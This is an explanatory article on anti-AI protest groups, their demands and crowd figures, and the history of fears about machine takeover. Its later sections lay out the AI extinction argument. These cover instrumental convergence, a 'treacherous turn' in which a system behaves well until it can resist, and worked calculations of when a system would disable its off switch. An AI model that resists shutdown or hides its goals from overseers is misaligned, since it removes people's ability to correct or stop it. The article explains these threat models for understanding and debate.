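# Public protest against advanced AI and the fear that it will cause human extinction

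## What the protesters fear and what they demand

Since 2023, campaign groups in Europe and North America have demonstrated against the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. They say these companies are trying to build machines more capable than people, that nobody knows how to control such machines, and that everyone could die as a result. The main groups are PauseAI, which began in the Netherlands in 2023; Stop AI, which activists in California started in 2024; and Stop the AI Race, led by the former AI researcher Michaël Trazzi. They usually target OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; and Google DeepMind. According to Anews' *London protest calls for stricter AI regulation amid growing safety concerns* (2026), hundreds of people walked from the BBC's offices to Downing Street on 21 November 2026 with placards such as "Just don't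 build AGI" and "AI is an extinction threat".

AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, an AI system that can do roughly all the intellectual work a person can do. Definitions differ somewhat, which matters when someone claims that AGI is near or has arrived. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), OpenAI uses the term for AI that can outperform people across most economically valuable work. Stop AI's undated proposal to governments uses a stricter definition, a system more intelligent and more productive than any single person in every field. Superintelligence is a system that greatly exceeds people in nearly all intellectual work. Stop AI expects it to follow soon after AGI, because an AGI able to do AI research could improve its own design.

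A model is the core of an AI system, a very large set of numbers that determines how the system responds. Developers train the model by having computers repeatedly adjust these numbers until the system's output scores well on some measure. They do not choose the numbers by hand. A frontier model is one of the most capable general models at a given time. OpenAI's GPT-4 was one in 2023, and its GPT-6 Astra was one in September 2026.

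Because training rewards results, developers can end up with a system that scores well for reasons they did not intend. Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, stop or replace the system. It need not end in extinction. Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI* reports that Alastair, a 60-year-old at the November march, called loss of control the likely outcome of present progress and extinction the worst case.

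### Revolt and unintended goals

News reports often mix two different accounts of how AI would cause a disaster. In the older one, familiar from films, machines come to resent the people who made them and rise up, which would require something like feelings, such as a grievance or a wish to be free. In the other, a very capable system works towards a goal that its makers did not intend, and people are in its way, perhaps because they might switch it off or because they use land and energy that would serve the goal. *Inside the AI resistance*, by the journalist Farahn Morgan (2026), retells the standard illustration, which comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. A powerful system is instructed to make as many paperclips as possible, and it does so even if that means eliminating people. The system does not need to hate anyone, and "goal" here means only that its actions tend reliably towards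 some result, as a chess program's moves tend towards checkmate.

Which picture the protesters hold decides which objections reach them. Somebody who replies that computers have no feelings has answered the first and left the second alone. (The second has weak points of its own, since several disputable steps lie between an unintended goal and the death of everyone.)

The organised groups hold the second view. Guido Reichstadter, a co-founder of Stop AI who left it in August 2025, told Morgan that AI systems could become powerful enough to control the world "even without consciousness". Stop AI argues that no experiment can prove that an AGI "will never want something that will lead to our extinction", and compares the danger to the many less intelligent species that people have wiped out. People mostly destroyed those species by hunting them or clearing their habitats, without any quarrel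 with them, so the comparison does not imply a revolt, even if the word "want" may suggest one. In its published proposal, PauseAI (2024) attributes the danger to the problem of alignment, which it says may be unsolvable.

There is less evidence of how Stop the AI Race thinks the disaster would happen, because its demand includes no explanation. Africanews' *Protesters target OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco over AI safety fears* (2026) reports that one of its organisers, Hunter Glenn, spoke of "runaway AI" as a threat to human survival. That fits loss of control better than revolt, though a single phrase is weak evidence.

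Individual marchers can mix the film idea of a power-hungry machine with the idea of a machine pursuing a goal its makers did not intend. Chris, 33, said in an interview published by Yeni Şafak that a superintelligence might extinguish human life in a "quest to attain further power", which could come from a film, but in the same sentence he said it would "do whatever it thinks it's been programmed to do". A Stop AI banner that read "AI Will Kill Us All" fits either idea, and a reader who knows only the films will think of the films. Sympathetic journalists sometimes do the same. In Huck's *The people fighting back against an AI future*, Ginnia Cheng introduces Laiba Rehman, a PauseAI volunteer who has put her astrophysics degree on hold because she believes AI could end humanity within two years, and then turns to unemployment with the words "Forget killer robots."

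### Pause, ban and conditional pause

The groups agree more on the danger than on the remedy. Their demands include a pause, which would temporarily halt the training of more capable general models but leave existing ones in use, and a ban, which would be a permanent or open-ended prohibition on building AGI or superintelligence. A third demand is a conditional pause, in which a company promises to stop training more capable models if every other major developer credibly stops too. Stop the AI Race demands this promise from company heads by name, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind.

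| Demand | What would stop | For how long | Who would enforce it | Who asks for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | Training of general models more powerful than GPT-4; narrow systems, such as image recognition for cancer diagnosis, continue | Until developers can build such models safely and under democratic control | An international agency under a treaty; single countries could start alone | PauseAI |
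| Ban | All work on general-purpose models at or above GPT-4's level; existing ones destroyed | Permanently | Governments, which would also track computer hardware | Stop AI |
| Conditional pause | Development of new frontier models; existing ones stay in use | Temporarily, with no end date in the demand | At first nobody beyond the companies that promise; later an international agreement | Stop the AI Race |

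PauseAI's proposal is the most detailed of the three on how a halt would work. The group wants every member state of the United Nations to sign a treaty creating a body similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. The new body would license large training runs, and would license the release of finished models after outside testers had checked them for dangerous abilities. The pause would cover any general model that met one of three tests: more than 10¹² parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), more than 10²⁵ arithmetical operations in training, or abilities its developers expect to exceed GPT-4's. To catch violations, PauseAI suggests tracking specialised chips, inspecting data centres, monitoring energy use and rewarding whistleblowers. The plan depends on the fact that few firms make the chips.

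A threshold tied to a 2023 model soon becomes outdated. In a version dated February 2025, PauseAI (2025) removed GPT-4 from its headline and asked for a temporary pause on training "the most powerful general AI systems". By 2026, the group was calling the pause "an instrument, not our end goal" in its strategy statement, *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*. It promised to back a better instrument if one appeared, but insisted that a movement needs a single clear demand to rally behind.

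Stop AI goes much further. It wants governments to destroy every general-purpose model at or above GPT-4's level, which now includes the chatbots that ordinary people use, and to disband the companies that exist only to make them. It would first outlaw any neural network (the type of program behind nearly all current AI) whose training took more than 10²⁵ operations. It would then lower the limit to 10¹², which it likens to the power of Watson, the IBM computer that won *Jeopardy!* in 2011. But Watson's figure is a speed, in operations per second, while the limit is a total for a whole training run, and a modern graphics chip performs 10¹² operations in a fraction of a second. Read literally, the rule would ban almost every neural network in use, although Stop AI says it does not necessarily want to ban all AI and means to leave room for specialised tools.

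Supporters of a pause and supporters of a ban disagree about whether evidence could ever establish that advanced AI is safe. PauseAI would allow training to resume once somebody could guarantee its safety, but never if alignment proved impossible, so its pause could be permanent. Stop AI holds that no such guarantee can exist, because no experiment shows that a system will stay safe forever. It wants a new American agency whose members must already believe that controlling an AGI is impossible, so nobody there would be inclined to lift the ban. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, arranged a statement that falls between these positions. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) calls this a "ban", but the signatories asked for a prohibition on superintelligence only until there was "broad scientific consensus"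 that developers could proceed safely and controllably.

The conditional pause is a smaller demand, addressed to different people. *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race* (Sloan, 2026) quotes it as requiring the head of every major AI company to "publicly commit to pausing frontier model development" if every other major laboratory in the world "credibly does the same". A company could make the promise today and lose nothing to its rivals, because the promise takes effect only when they stop. For the same reason, if any major laboratory refuses, the others are not bound. The demand does not define what would count as credible. Trazzi told a San Francisco television station in March 2026 that agreement comes first, and that he thought "we can enforce this" once everyone has agreed (Campbell, 2026, *SF protesters call for AI pause at Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI*).

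The group has since asked for more than promises. By July, according to Hindustan Times' *Over 200 protesters march to OpenAI, Google DeepMind offices demanding AI regulation*, it wanted an international agreement, including China, under which existing systems would stay in use and researchers would move to alignment and narrower applications. By September, Africanews reported, it wanted a global treaty to limit what advanced AI can do and to enforce safety standards, which brings its demands close to PauseAI's.

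Headlines seldom preserve these distinctions. Anews described the London march of 21 November as a call for stricter regulation, while Yeni Şafak described it as a demand for a pause. Protesters also use terms of their own. KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026) covers a nationwide American protest in October 2026, where protesters asked for a "freeze" and for new laws from Congress.

### Groups with other grievances

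Many people joined the marches against AI for reasons other than fear of extinction. Pull the Plug, a British group, is the clearest case. Its founders are Harry Atkinson, a former film story editor, and Frieda Lurken, a co-founder of the climate group Extinction Rebellion. In *Sign Up to March Against The Machines*, its online invitation to a London march on 5 December 2026, the group objects to surveillance, misinformation, the use of copyrighted work to build language models, and the environmental damage of data centres. It also disputes the government's promise that AI will create jobs, but the page does not mention extinction.

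Pull the Plug also proposes a different kind of remedy from PauseAI's. It wants legally binding citizens' assemblies, in which ordinary members of the public would decide how AI develops, according to Transformer's *'Scream if you want to move slower!'*. Such an assembly could vote to keep building frontier models. PauseAI talks about democratic control too, but it has already decided that it wants a pause for now.

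The two kinds of group have nonetheless marched together. On 28 February 2026 PauseAI and Pull the Plug led a march past the London offices of several AI companies, which PauseAI had advertised as the first coalition march of AI activist groups. Maxime Fournes, the head of PauseAI's international organisation, told the crowd that they disagreed about much but all agreed on the need to "slow down". Lurken told Transformer that both camps had good points and that people need not set them against each other.

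The division between the camps has also blurred. Formosa Deportiva's *Pull the plug*, a repost of a press report from October 2026, describes a 28-year-old bartender who joined Pull the Plug out of alarm at catastrophic risk. Stop AI had begun moving in the other direction earlier. It always listed job losses and fake images alongside extinction, and it gave such issues more room after choosing a new leader in autumn 2025. Wynd Kaufmyn, one of its organisers, told Morgan that "we don't want the message to be all doom". At the San Francisco march of 11 July 2026, marchers complained of rents, job cuts and environmental harm as well as existential risk, according to Financial Express' *'Stop AI Race'* (2026). The number of marchers is therefore an unreliable measure of how many people fear extinction, even at a protest whose organisers put that fear first.

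### Whose crowd figure

It may not be a reliable count of marchers either. Published figures for that July march differ by a factor of about two. The Hindustan Times gave "over 200" and credited the *San Francisco Chronicle*, which had interviewed people there. Financial Express gave about 400 and named no source. Hunter (2026) wrote only of "hundreds" in *Photos*, a picture report for the local newsroom Mission Local. The novelist Robin Sloan, who took part, put the crowd in "the low hundreds". None of them explains how anyone counted the crowd. The lower figure seems somewhat safer because it has a named source and is consistent with the estimate from Sloan, who admired the march and had no motive to make it look small.

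Attendance estimates for the February march in London varied much more. PauseAI (2026) announced a turnout of more than 300. Transformer reported an estimate of 300 at the peak, alongside Pull the Plug's figure of 500 for the whole day, including a discussion meeting after the march. These figures could all be right, because a peak and a day's total measure different things. In Extinction Rebellion UK's *March Against the Machines* (2026), a volunteer who was there writes of "thousands", but no other account supports this, and the organisers claimed far fewer despite having an incentive to report a large crowd.

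These crowds are so small that whether an event set a record can depend on the source. After a march in San Francisco on 21 March 2026, Trazzi said nearly 200 people had taken part and called it the biggest AI safety protest in American history. Campbell, who covered the march for local television, put the crowd at "dozens".

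## Machine revolt in fiction, early computing and anti-technology movements, 1863–1999

In 1863 Samuel Butler, an Englishman then farming sheep in New Zealand, proposed stopping machines before they overtook people. His letter *Darwin Among the Machines* appeared in The Press, in Christchurch, on 13 June under the pen name Cellarius. It applied the reasoning of *On the Origin of Species*, which Charles Darwin had published less than four years earlier, to watches and steam engines. TechSpot suggests that the letter may be the first published argument for halting technology to keep machines from dominating humanity.

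### Butler's argument

Butler argued that machines were evolving much faster than plants and animals, which had barely changed while machinery advanced from the lever to the *Great Eastern*, a giant steamship. People drove this evolution by keeping the machines that served them and abandoning the rest. They were also giving machines a "self-regulating, self-acting power" that would one day do for machines what intellect had done for humanity. More and more people were spending their lives tending engines. Butler concluded that machines would eventually hold "the real supremacy over the world" and that people should destroy all of them immediately.

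He did not expect the machines to kill anyone. People would become to machines what horses and dogs are to people, and would probably live better than before, because the machines would need somebody to build, fuel and repair them.

Butler rewrote the letter twice and put the result into *Erewhon* (1872), a satirical novel about a country that has destroyed its machinery. In the chapter *The Book of the Machines*, the narrator translates the treatise that persuaded the inhabitants to do so. Its fictional author admits that existing machines are harmless, but fears "the extraordinary rapidity with which they are becoming something very different". He wants people to check this movement while they still can, and would even destroy the most advanced existing machines. Present-day campaigners also argue for acting before the danger is plain, but of the main groups only Stop AI would go that far.

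Some steps of the argument are stronger than others. Machines do change faster than species, but the speed of change does not determine what they become. If people decide which machines survive, they will presumably keep the obedient ones. The Erewhonian author raises this objection himself and answers that machines "serve that they may rule", meaning that each useful machine leaves people less able to live without it.

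People do depend on machines. Butler claimed that humanity would die out within six weeks if it lost all its machines and the knowledge of how to make more. But people can depend on something without being ruled by it, as many societies depend on wheat to avoid starvation. To rule, machines would have to make decisions that people could not overturn, and Butler could point only to devices such as the governor, which keeps a steam engine at a steady speed.

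Dependence also means that destroying the machines would do great harm. In the letter Butler answered this difficulty by arguing that if people cannot destroy their machines, that proves they are already slaves. No reply could count against this argument. He showed the harm in the novel, where the Erewhonian gives up on total destruction and asks only for the removal of everything invented in the past three hundred years. After years of arguing over a mangle popular with washerwomen, the country settles on 271 years, and civil wars then nearly ruin it.

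Butler's reassurance that the machines would be kind depends on their needing people to reproduce. He conceded that they might one day reproduce without human help, but did not say what would happen to people then. He never argued that machines would cause human extinction, though such an argument could start from this concession.

Butler may not have believed the rest either. In a preface to *Erewhon*, he described the machine chapters as an example of "the specious misuse of analogy", aimed at a book he declined to name, and denied that he was laughing at Darwin. A second Erewhonian philosopher in the novel argues the opposite view, that machines are extra limbs and a man with a spade has lengthened his arm.

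### Robots that kill, and Asimov's complaint

In Butler's story people destroy the machines. The Czech writer Karel Čapek reversed this in *R.U.R.* (1920), in which Robots destroy humanity. The work introduced the word "robot", from the Czech *robota*, meaning forced labour. Its Robots are living creatures that look like people and are made in a factory from artificial tissue.

Helena Glory comes to the island factory on behalf of a humanitarian league that wants to free the Robots, and marries Domin, the general manager. Ten years later, Robots do most of the world's work, governments have used them as soldiers, and women have stopped having children. Helena has persuaded one of the factory's scientists to secretly make some Robots more like people, and those Robots come to hate their masters. The Robots rise and kill everyone except Alquist, a builder, whom they spare because he works with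 his hands as they do. Helena has burned the only instructions for making Robots, so the Robots face extinction too, until two of them fall in love and Alquist sends them out as a new Adam and Eve.

Čapek's *R.U.R.* is largely about work and the people who organise it. The character Domin explains that "a working machine must not play the piano, must not feel happy", because a manufacturer wants a worker to have only what production needs. After Bernard Shaw, G. K. Chesterton and others had discussed the play in London, Čapek complained that critics paid the Robots too much attention. The online guide *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)* quotes him as saying he had been "much more interested in men than in Robots". In the story, the Robots nearly wipe out humanity out of resentment, which they develop only after somebody gives them something like feelings.

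In his introduction to *The Rest of the Robots* (1964), the American novelist Isaac Asimov complained that magazine writers kept repeating the same plot, in which "robots were created and destroyed their creator". He thought people should respond to dangerous knowledge by adding safeguards, as they put handles on knives. From 1942 his own robots obeyed three built-in laws. A robot may not injure a person or, by doing nothing, let one come to harm. It must obey people unless that would break the first law, and it must protect itself unless that would break either of the other two.

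Asimov then wrote stories in which robots obeyed the laws and things still went wrong. In "Runaround" (1942), two men on Mercury casually order a robot to fetch selenium from a dangerous pool. The robot was expensive, so its makers had strengthened its drive to protect itself. Near the pool, that drive exactly balances the weak order, and the robot, which has no grievance against the men, circles the pool while they run short of time.

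### Turing, Wiener and Good on control

The mathematician Alan Turing drew on Butler when discussing real computers in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a 1951 talk for a BBC discussion programme in Manchester. He supposed for the sake of argument that engineers could build thinking machines. These machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by conversing with one another, so they would soon outstrip people. "At some stage therefore we should have to expect the machines to take control," he said, citing *Erewhon*. He did not explain how they would do so or mention extinction, but he foresaw opposition from religious people and from intellectuals afraid of losing their jobs.

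In another broadcast that year, Turing said that people would feel humbled even if switching off the power at strategic moments worked. He called the prospect "remote" but "not astronomically remote". The 2015 article *Mocking AI Panic* quotes these words beside his remark about control.

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), explained how people might lose control of machines, which Turing had not done. He had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) rejected the common belief that a machine can produce only what somebody has put into it. He cited a checkers (draughts) program developed at IBM that reviewed past games and changed the weight it gave to factors such as the number and mobility of pieces. After 10 to 20 hours of this,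 it could beat the man who had programmed it, using tactics he had not foreseen.

A machine that learns in this way also works faster than its operators can follow. Wiener accepted that people might eventually understand any machine they could build, but perhaps only long after it had finished its task. Operators who do not understand what a machine is doing cannot tell when to switch it off.

Wiener then warned that a machine could do what it was told and still produce a result its owner did not want. In his example, the owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum output and goes bankrupt with a stock of unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener also cited W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death. He applied the same reasoning to nuclear war.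 A machine that learned strategy from war games with badly chosen rules might win on points even if the nation did not survive. When people cannot interfere in time, he wrote, they had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

None of these machines turns on its owner. An incomplete instruction and a machine too fast to stop are enough to cause disaster. Obedience would prevent a revolt but not this kind of disaster; the bottle factory ruins its owner by obeying him. Bostrom's paperclip story follows the same pattern with a far more capable machine.

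Norbert Wiener compared intelligent machines to clever Greek slaves who dominated their duller Roman masters, and wrote that "Complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". He also thought that the catastrophe Samuel Butler had predicted was coming nearer, although *Man and Machine in the 1960s*, by the historian Sungook Hong (2004), points out that he distinguished Butler's machines from newer ones capable of some thinking and communication. Time magazine reported Wiener's argument in January 1960, days after he presented it in a lecture. The headline was "Revolt of the Machines", according to *Norbert Wiener*, an online collection of his sayings.

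Arthur Samuel, the IBM researcher who had written the checkers program, replied to Wiener in *Science* that September. A machine "is not a genie" and "does not possess a will", he wrote, as quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel*. He argued that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or "subsidiary intentions" that follow from them. This answers the fear of revolt well, but it does little to address the bottle factory, where the intention was the owner's and the harm came from consequences he had not foreseen.

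*Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964), an article in *Fortune*, reported a better argument from Samuel. He held that people must understand thinking before they can build a machine that thinks, so their power to control such machines will grow along with their power to make them. This was reasonable when programmers wrote out every rule, but it is much weaker now that developers train capable systems without choosing the numbers inside them.

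When an interviewer asked Norbert Wiener in early 1964 whether machines might learn more than people, he replied "certainly not for a long time, if ever". Ironic Sans' *Norbert Wiener's Magazines* excerpts the interview.

The statistician I. J. Good had worked under Turing as a wartime codebreaker. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966), an article he completed in 1965, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He argued that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

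The proviso requires people to control the machine already, at least enough to get honest answers, before it can teach them how to control it. Gizmodo quotes the passage but stops just before the proviso. Good left the problem there in 1965 because he wanted the machine soon. His article opens with the claim that "the survival of man" depends on building one early. He had changed his mind by 1998, when he wrote an unpublished note that James Barrat quotes in *Our Final Invention* (2013). In it, Good suspected that "survival" should read "extinction", and thought international competition would prevent anyone from stopping.

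Other researchers had voiced similar doubts in public. The journalist Brad Darrach (1970) reported that some computer scientists feared intelligent machines might run out of control like the Golem, the clay servant of Jewish legend. Marvin Minsky, who led AI research at MIT, told him that people's limited minds "may not be able to control such immense mentalities", but continued his research.

### What opponents of machines fought about

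The Luddites, textile workers in the English Midlands and North, broke machinery for economic reasons between 1811 and 1816, half a century before Butler's letter. In Nottinghamshire they broke stocking frames, knitting machines that had existed since 1589. They objected to employers who used the frames to make shoddy stockings, hired workers without an apprenticeship and paid less than the customary rate, and they often spared the frames of employers who kept to the custom. Yorkshire's cloth finishers had more reason to hate the machines themselves, which replaced their skill. The historian Eric Hobsbawm later called such attacks "collective bargaining by riot". Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by death in 1812.

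When computers arrived, people still worried mainly about work, even when writers described machines as taking over. Rough Type's *The machines are taking over* describes a 1961 *Life* feature of the same title, which was mostly about office and factory jobs. Burck opened his *Fortune* article with Frankenstein's monster and the fear that machines might destroy humanity. But the three fears he found current in 1964 were that computers would cause mass unemployment, that they would make people feel inferior, and that people would leave moral and social decisions to them.

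Wiener too devoted much of his public effort to employment. According to Time's *Come the Revolution*, his "standard warning" to business managers was that automatic factories might come into use too quickly. He also sought help from trade unions, but found them poorly prepared for questions beyond their own trades. He saw no way to suppress the new technology. In a passage reprinted in Radical Notes' *The Dilemma of a Scientist in the Age of Cybernetics*, he wrote that it belonged to the age.

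CLODO, a clandestine French group, attacked computer companies around Toulouse between 1980 and 1983. Its name was an acronym for a committee to liquidate or divert computers, and also slang for a tramp. Its members, who said they worked with computers themselves, objected to surveillance and said those in power used computers to exploit people, keep files on them and repress them. Their concern about the people who controlled computers was nearly the opposite of the fear that nobody would control them.

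Theodore Kaczynski, an American former mathematician, wrote about machines beyond human control in his manifesto, *Industrial Society and Its Future*. He had killed three people and injured 23 others since 1978, and the *Washington Post* printed the manifesto in September 1995 because he had offered to stop killing if a major newspaper published it. Most of its 232 numbered paragraphs concern the loss of freedom in industrial society, but a few imagine computers that do everything better than people. Like Butler, but without irony, Kaczynski argued that people would drift into dependence on machines. They would eventually have to accept the machines' decisions, because switching them off would amount to suicide. He did not think that people would choose to hand over power or that machines would deliberately seize it.

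Association with Kaczynski has hurt critics of technology ever since. Police arrested him in April 1996, the same month that several hundred people met at a Quaker meeting house in Barnesville, Ohio, for the Second Luddite Congress. Its organiser, Scott Savage, edited a magazine about plain living, and the participants favoured passive resistance to consumerism and computer technology, not violence like Kaczynski's. Reporters and opponents still linked such people to him because both rejected industrial society, but that similarity has no bearing on whether any particular criticism is correct.

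The congress was about protecting family life, local communities, craft and the land, not about machines replacing humanity. Kirkpatrick Sale, a prominent neo-Luddite writer, bet money in 1995 that civilisation would collapse by 2020, but the causes he named were economic breakdown, war between rich and poor, and environmental disaster.

### Where the fear and the opposition met

From 1863 to 1999, the fear that machines would take over and the organised opposition to machines were largely separate. Butler, Turing, Wiener and Good influenced other writers and scientists, but none of them led a movement to stop intelligent machines. The movements that did oppose machines fought over wages, files kept on people, and ways of life. One likely reason is that an employer's textile frame or a police database already existed and was harming people, while intelligent machines were still speculative.

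Kaczynski is an exception because he both feared machine control and acted against technology, but he acted alone and the fear was a small part of his case. Wiener's protest is a weaker exception. After the atomic bombings he refused to work for government or industry, and in January 1947 he published an article called "A Scientist Rebels". According to The New York Review of Books' *Norbert Wiener*, he objected to science done in secret for military and industrial authorities, which he feared would make computers and automatic machinery dangerous too.

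The closest thing to an organised counterexample was Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, which began in 1981 as a group of computer scientists at Xerox's research centre in California. Its members feared that the military was trusting computers with decisions about nuclear war, and they campaigned against President Reagan's planned missile defence system, arguing that nobody could make its software reliable enough. Like Wiener in his passage on war games, they feared mass death from a machine that people could not correct in time. But they were worried about a faulty warning or defence system, not a machine as intelligent as a person, and they campaigned only to keep computers out of decisions about nuclear war.

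## The modern extinction argument and the years almost without protest, 2000–2022

Bill Joy, the co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, came across a passage from Kaczynski's manifesto in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. The passage described people drifting into dependence on machines. Joy found the reasoning hard to dismiss and was dismayed to learn who had written it. In *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000), an essay in *Wired* magazine, he warned that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules) threatened to make humans "an endangered species". He was especially worried that the products of these technologies might copy themselves. He proposed "relinquishment", an agreement not to develop the most dangerous technologies.

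Joy had linked the fear of extinction to a demand to stop, and unlike Butler, he was clearly serious. By July he had raised the demand at several Aspen Institute forums and on CNN, according to Karin (2000), who directed an American supercomputing partnership. Brown and Duguid, two writers on technology and society, compared the debate to that of the 1950s, when enthusiasts expected a nuclear power plant in every home and pessimists expected nuclear apocalypse. No protest movement formed around Joy's essay.

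Joy worried mostly about robots that would outcompete people and about individuals who might use self-copying technology to kill. He said little about how a system with a harmless purpose could kill everyone. That explanation came largely from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American writer who co-founded the Singularity Institute in 2000 to speed up the arrival of superintelligence. He soon decided that a superintelligence would probably kill everyone unless its designers first learned how to give it safe goals, and the institute, which was renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013, turned to that problem instead. In a 2008 book chapter he wrote that an AI need not hate people to kill them, since they are made of atoms that it could use for something else.

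The same year, the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2008) generalized the idea in *The Basic AI Drives*. He argued that, "unless explicitly counteracted", sufficiently advanced systems of any design would tend to improve themselves, protect themselves from harm and acquire resources. Some goals are exceptions. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives*, a reference page from a forum that Yudkowsky started, gives the example of a system whose goal is to use as few resources as possible.

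Nick Bostrom, who directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, drew these ideas together in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The book sold well, and within months the physicist Stephen Hawking and the businessman Elon Musk gave similar warnings to a much larger audience.

### The argument in six steps

The argument that came out of this work runs roughly as follows.

1. AI systems may come to exceed people in nearly all intellectual work.
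2. Intelligence does not fix goals, so a very capable system could have almost any goal.
3. Goals are hard to specify, so a capable system may well end up with one that its makers did not intend.
4. Very different goals give a capable system the same intermediate aims, such as staying switched on, keeping its goal unchanged and gaining resources. This is instrumental convergence.
5. A system with an unintended goal may behave well while people can still stop it, and resist only once it is able to succeed.
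6. People then lose control, and they die because the system removes them as an obstacle or uses up what they need to live.

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) give a similar sequence in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, but include Good's intelligence explosion as a separate step. The argument does not strictly need an explosion, because people could also lose control of systems that improved slowly, though they would have more chances to notice a bad goal and correct it.

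The claim that intelligence does not determine goals goes back to the philosopher David Hume, and Bostrom called it the orthogonality thesis. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the leading AI textbook, illustrated it in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019) by pointing out that improving a self-driving car's driving will not make it refuse to visit addresses divisible by 17. The thesis shows only that a brilliant system could have a terrible goal. To show that such a goal is likely, the argument relies on the difficulty of specifying goals.

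Russell explained that difficulty in a comment that appears in MIRI's *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015). If a system can affect *n* features of the world but its objective mentions only *k* of them, it will often push the others to extreme values, because it can sacrifice them for even a tiny gain in the features that count. For example, a system whose only objective is to shorten car journeys in a city might remove every pedestrian crossing.

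Even a modest goal could lead an AI system to seek resources. Marvin Minsky suggested that a machine trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem in mathematics, might turn the whole Earth into computers. But the scenario requires a system that keeps trying to improve its chance of success, however small the improvement and however great the harm to everything else.

The last step of the argument, from loss of control to extinction, has the least support. Butler's machines would have kept people alive because they needed somebody to build and repair them. The modern argument assumes a system that can run its own factories and power stations, so it would not have that reason to spare anyone. That does not mean everyone would die, because a system beyond human control might leave people alone if doing so took few resources, or if its goal happened to include their survival.

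Somebody who finds every step plausible may still think the conclusion unlikely, because all of the steps have to hold. In 2021 the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith estimated the probability of each step in his own six-step version, assuming that the earlier steps had happened and setting a deadline of 2070. He gave 65% to powerful planning systems becoming feasible, 80% to strong incentives to build them, 40% to safe systems being much harder to build than dangerous but attractive ones, 65% to some systems seeking power in damaging ways, 40% to this leaving all of humanity permanently powerless, and 95% to that outcome being an existential catastrophe. Multiplied together, these figures give about 5%. He later raised his estimate to more than 10%, which suggests that the evidence constrained such numbers only loosely.

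### When a system would disable its off switch

A system with no fear of death might still resist being switched off. Suppose that finishing its task has a value of 1 and failing has a value of 0, and that there is a 10% chance that somebody will switch it off before it finishes. If it leaves the switch alone, its expected value is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. If it disables the switch, its expected value is 1. A system that always picks the action with the highest expected value will disable the switch. Russell's version of the argument uses a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee.

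This result assumes that the system has information about the switch and can plan around it. It also assumes that the task is the system's only goal, that the system has no uncertainty about whether the task is worth doing, and that disabling the switch has no drawbacks and always works.

Suppose instead that an attempt to disable the switch fails with probability *q*, and that people shut the system down whenever an attempt fails. Disabling is then worth 1 − *q*, so it beats 0.9 only if *q* is below 10%. A weak system that would fail half the time leaves the switch alone, because 0.5 is less than 0.9. If the same system keeps the same goal but becomes skilled enough to fail only 1% of the time, it disables the switch, because 0.99 is more than 0.9. Bostrom called this kind of change a treacherous turn, and it is why he did not think good behaviour in tests would prove a system safe.

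*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) showed how the result changes if the system is unsure what people want. The robot in the paper aims to do whatever is good for a person, but does not know whether its plan would achieve that. It can carry out the plan at once, switch itself off, or propose the plan and wait while the person decides whether to press the switch.

Suppose the robot believes its plan has an 80% chance of being worth +1 to the person who can switch it off and a 20% chance of being worth −1. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and switching itself off is worth 0. If she always knows whether the plan is good, proposing it to her is worth 0.8, because she will allow a good plan and stop a bad one. The robot therefore does better by leaving the switch working, and if she presses it, that is evidence that the plan was bad.

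But people make mistakes. If she chooses wrongly with probability *e*, proposing the plan is worth 0.8 − *e*, which exceeds 0.6 only when *e* is below 0.2. When a good plan would gain as much as a bad one would lose, as here, the robot defers only if she is less likely to be wrong than it is. A robot that is 99% sure of its plan would override anyone who is wrong more than 1% of the time.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved more general results. If the person is perfectly rational, waiting for her decision is never worse than the alternatives. If the robot is certain of her preferences, waiting is best only when she is perfectly rational. They also worked out the case in which the robot's beliefs about the plan's value follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The advantage of waiting is then

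Δ = σ² E[π′] − |μ| Pr(C)

Here E[π′] measures how much more readily the person allows a plan as its value rises, and Pr(C) is the probability that she overrides the robot's best guess. Greater uncertainty makes waiting more attractive, and a strong expectation in either direction makes it less attractive. Sometimes the robot should not wait. For example, they noted that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch.

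A robot that doubts itself more than the evidence warrants is less useful. The model also covers only a single decision, in which the person's choice is the robot's only source of information about her preferences. If the robot could get that information elsewhere, it might disable the switch, learn what it needs to know and then decide for itself. The larger problem is that the robot starts out with the aim of doing what is good for the person. Nobody knew how to give a real system that aim, so the paper only shows what a solution might look like.

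### Mars, lizards and the drive to dominate

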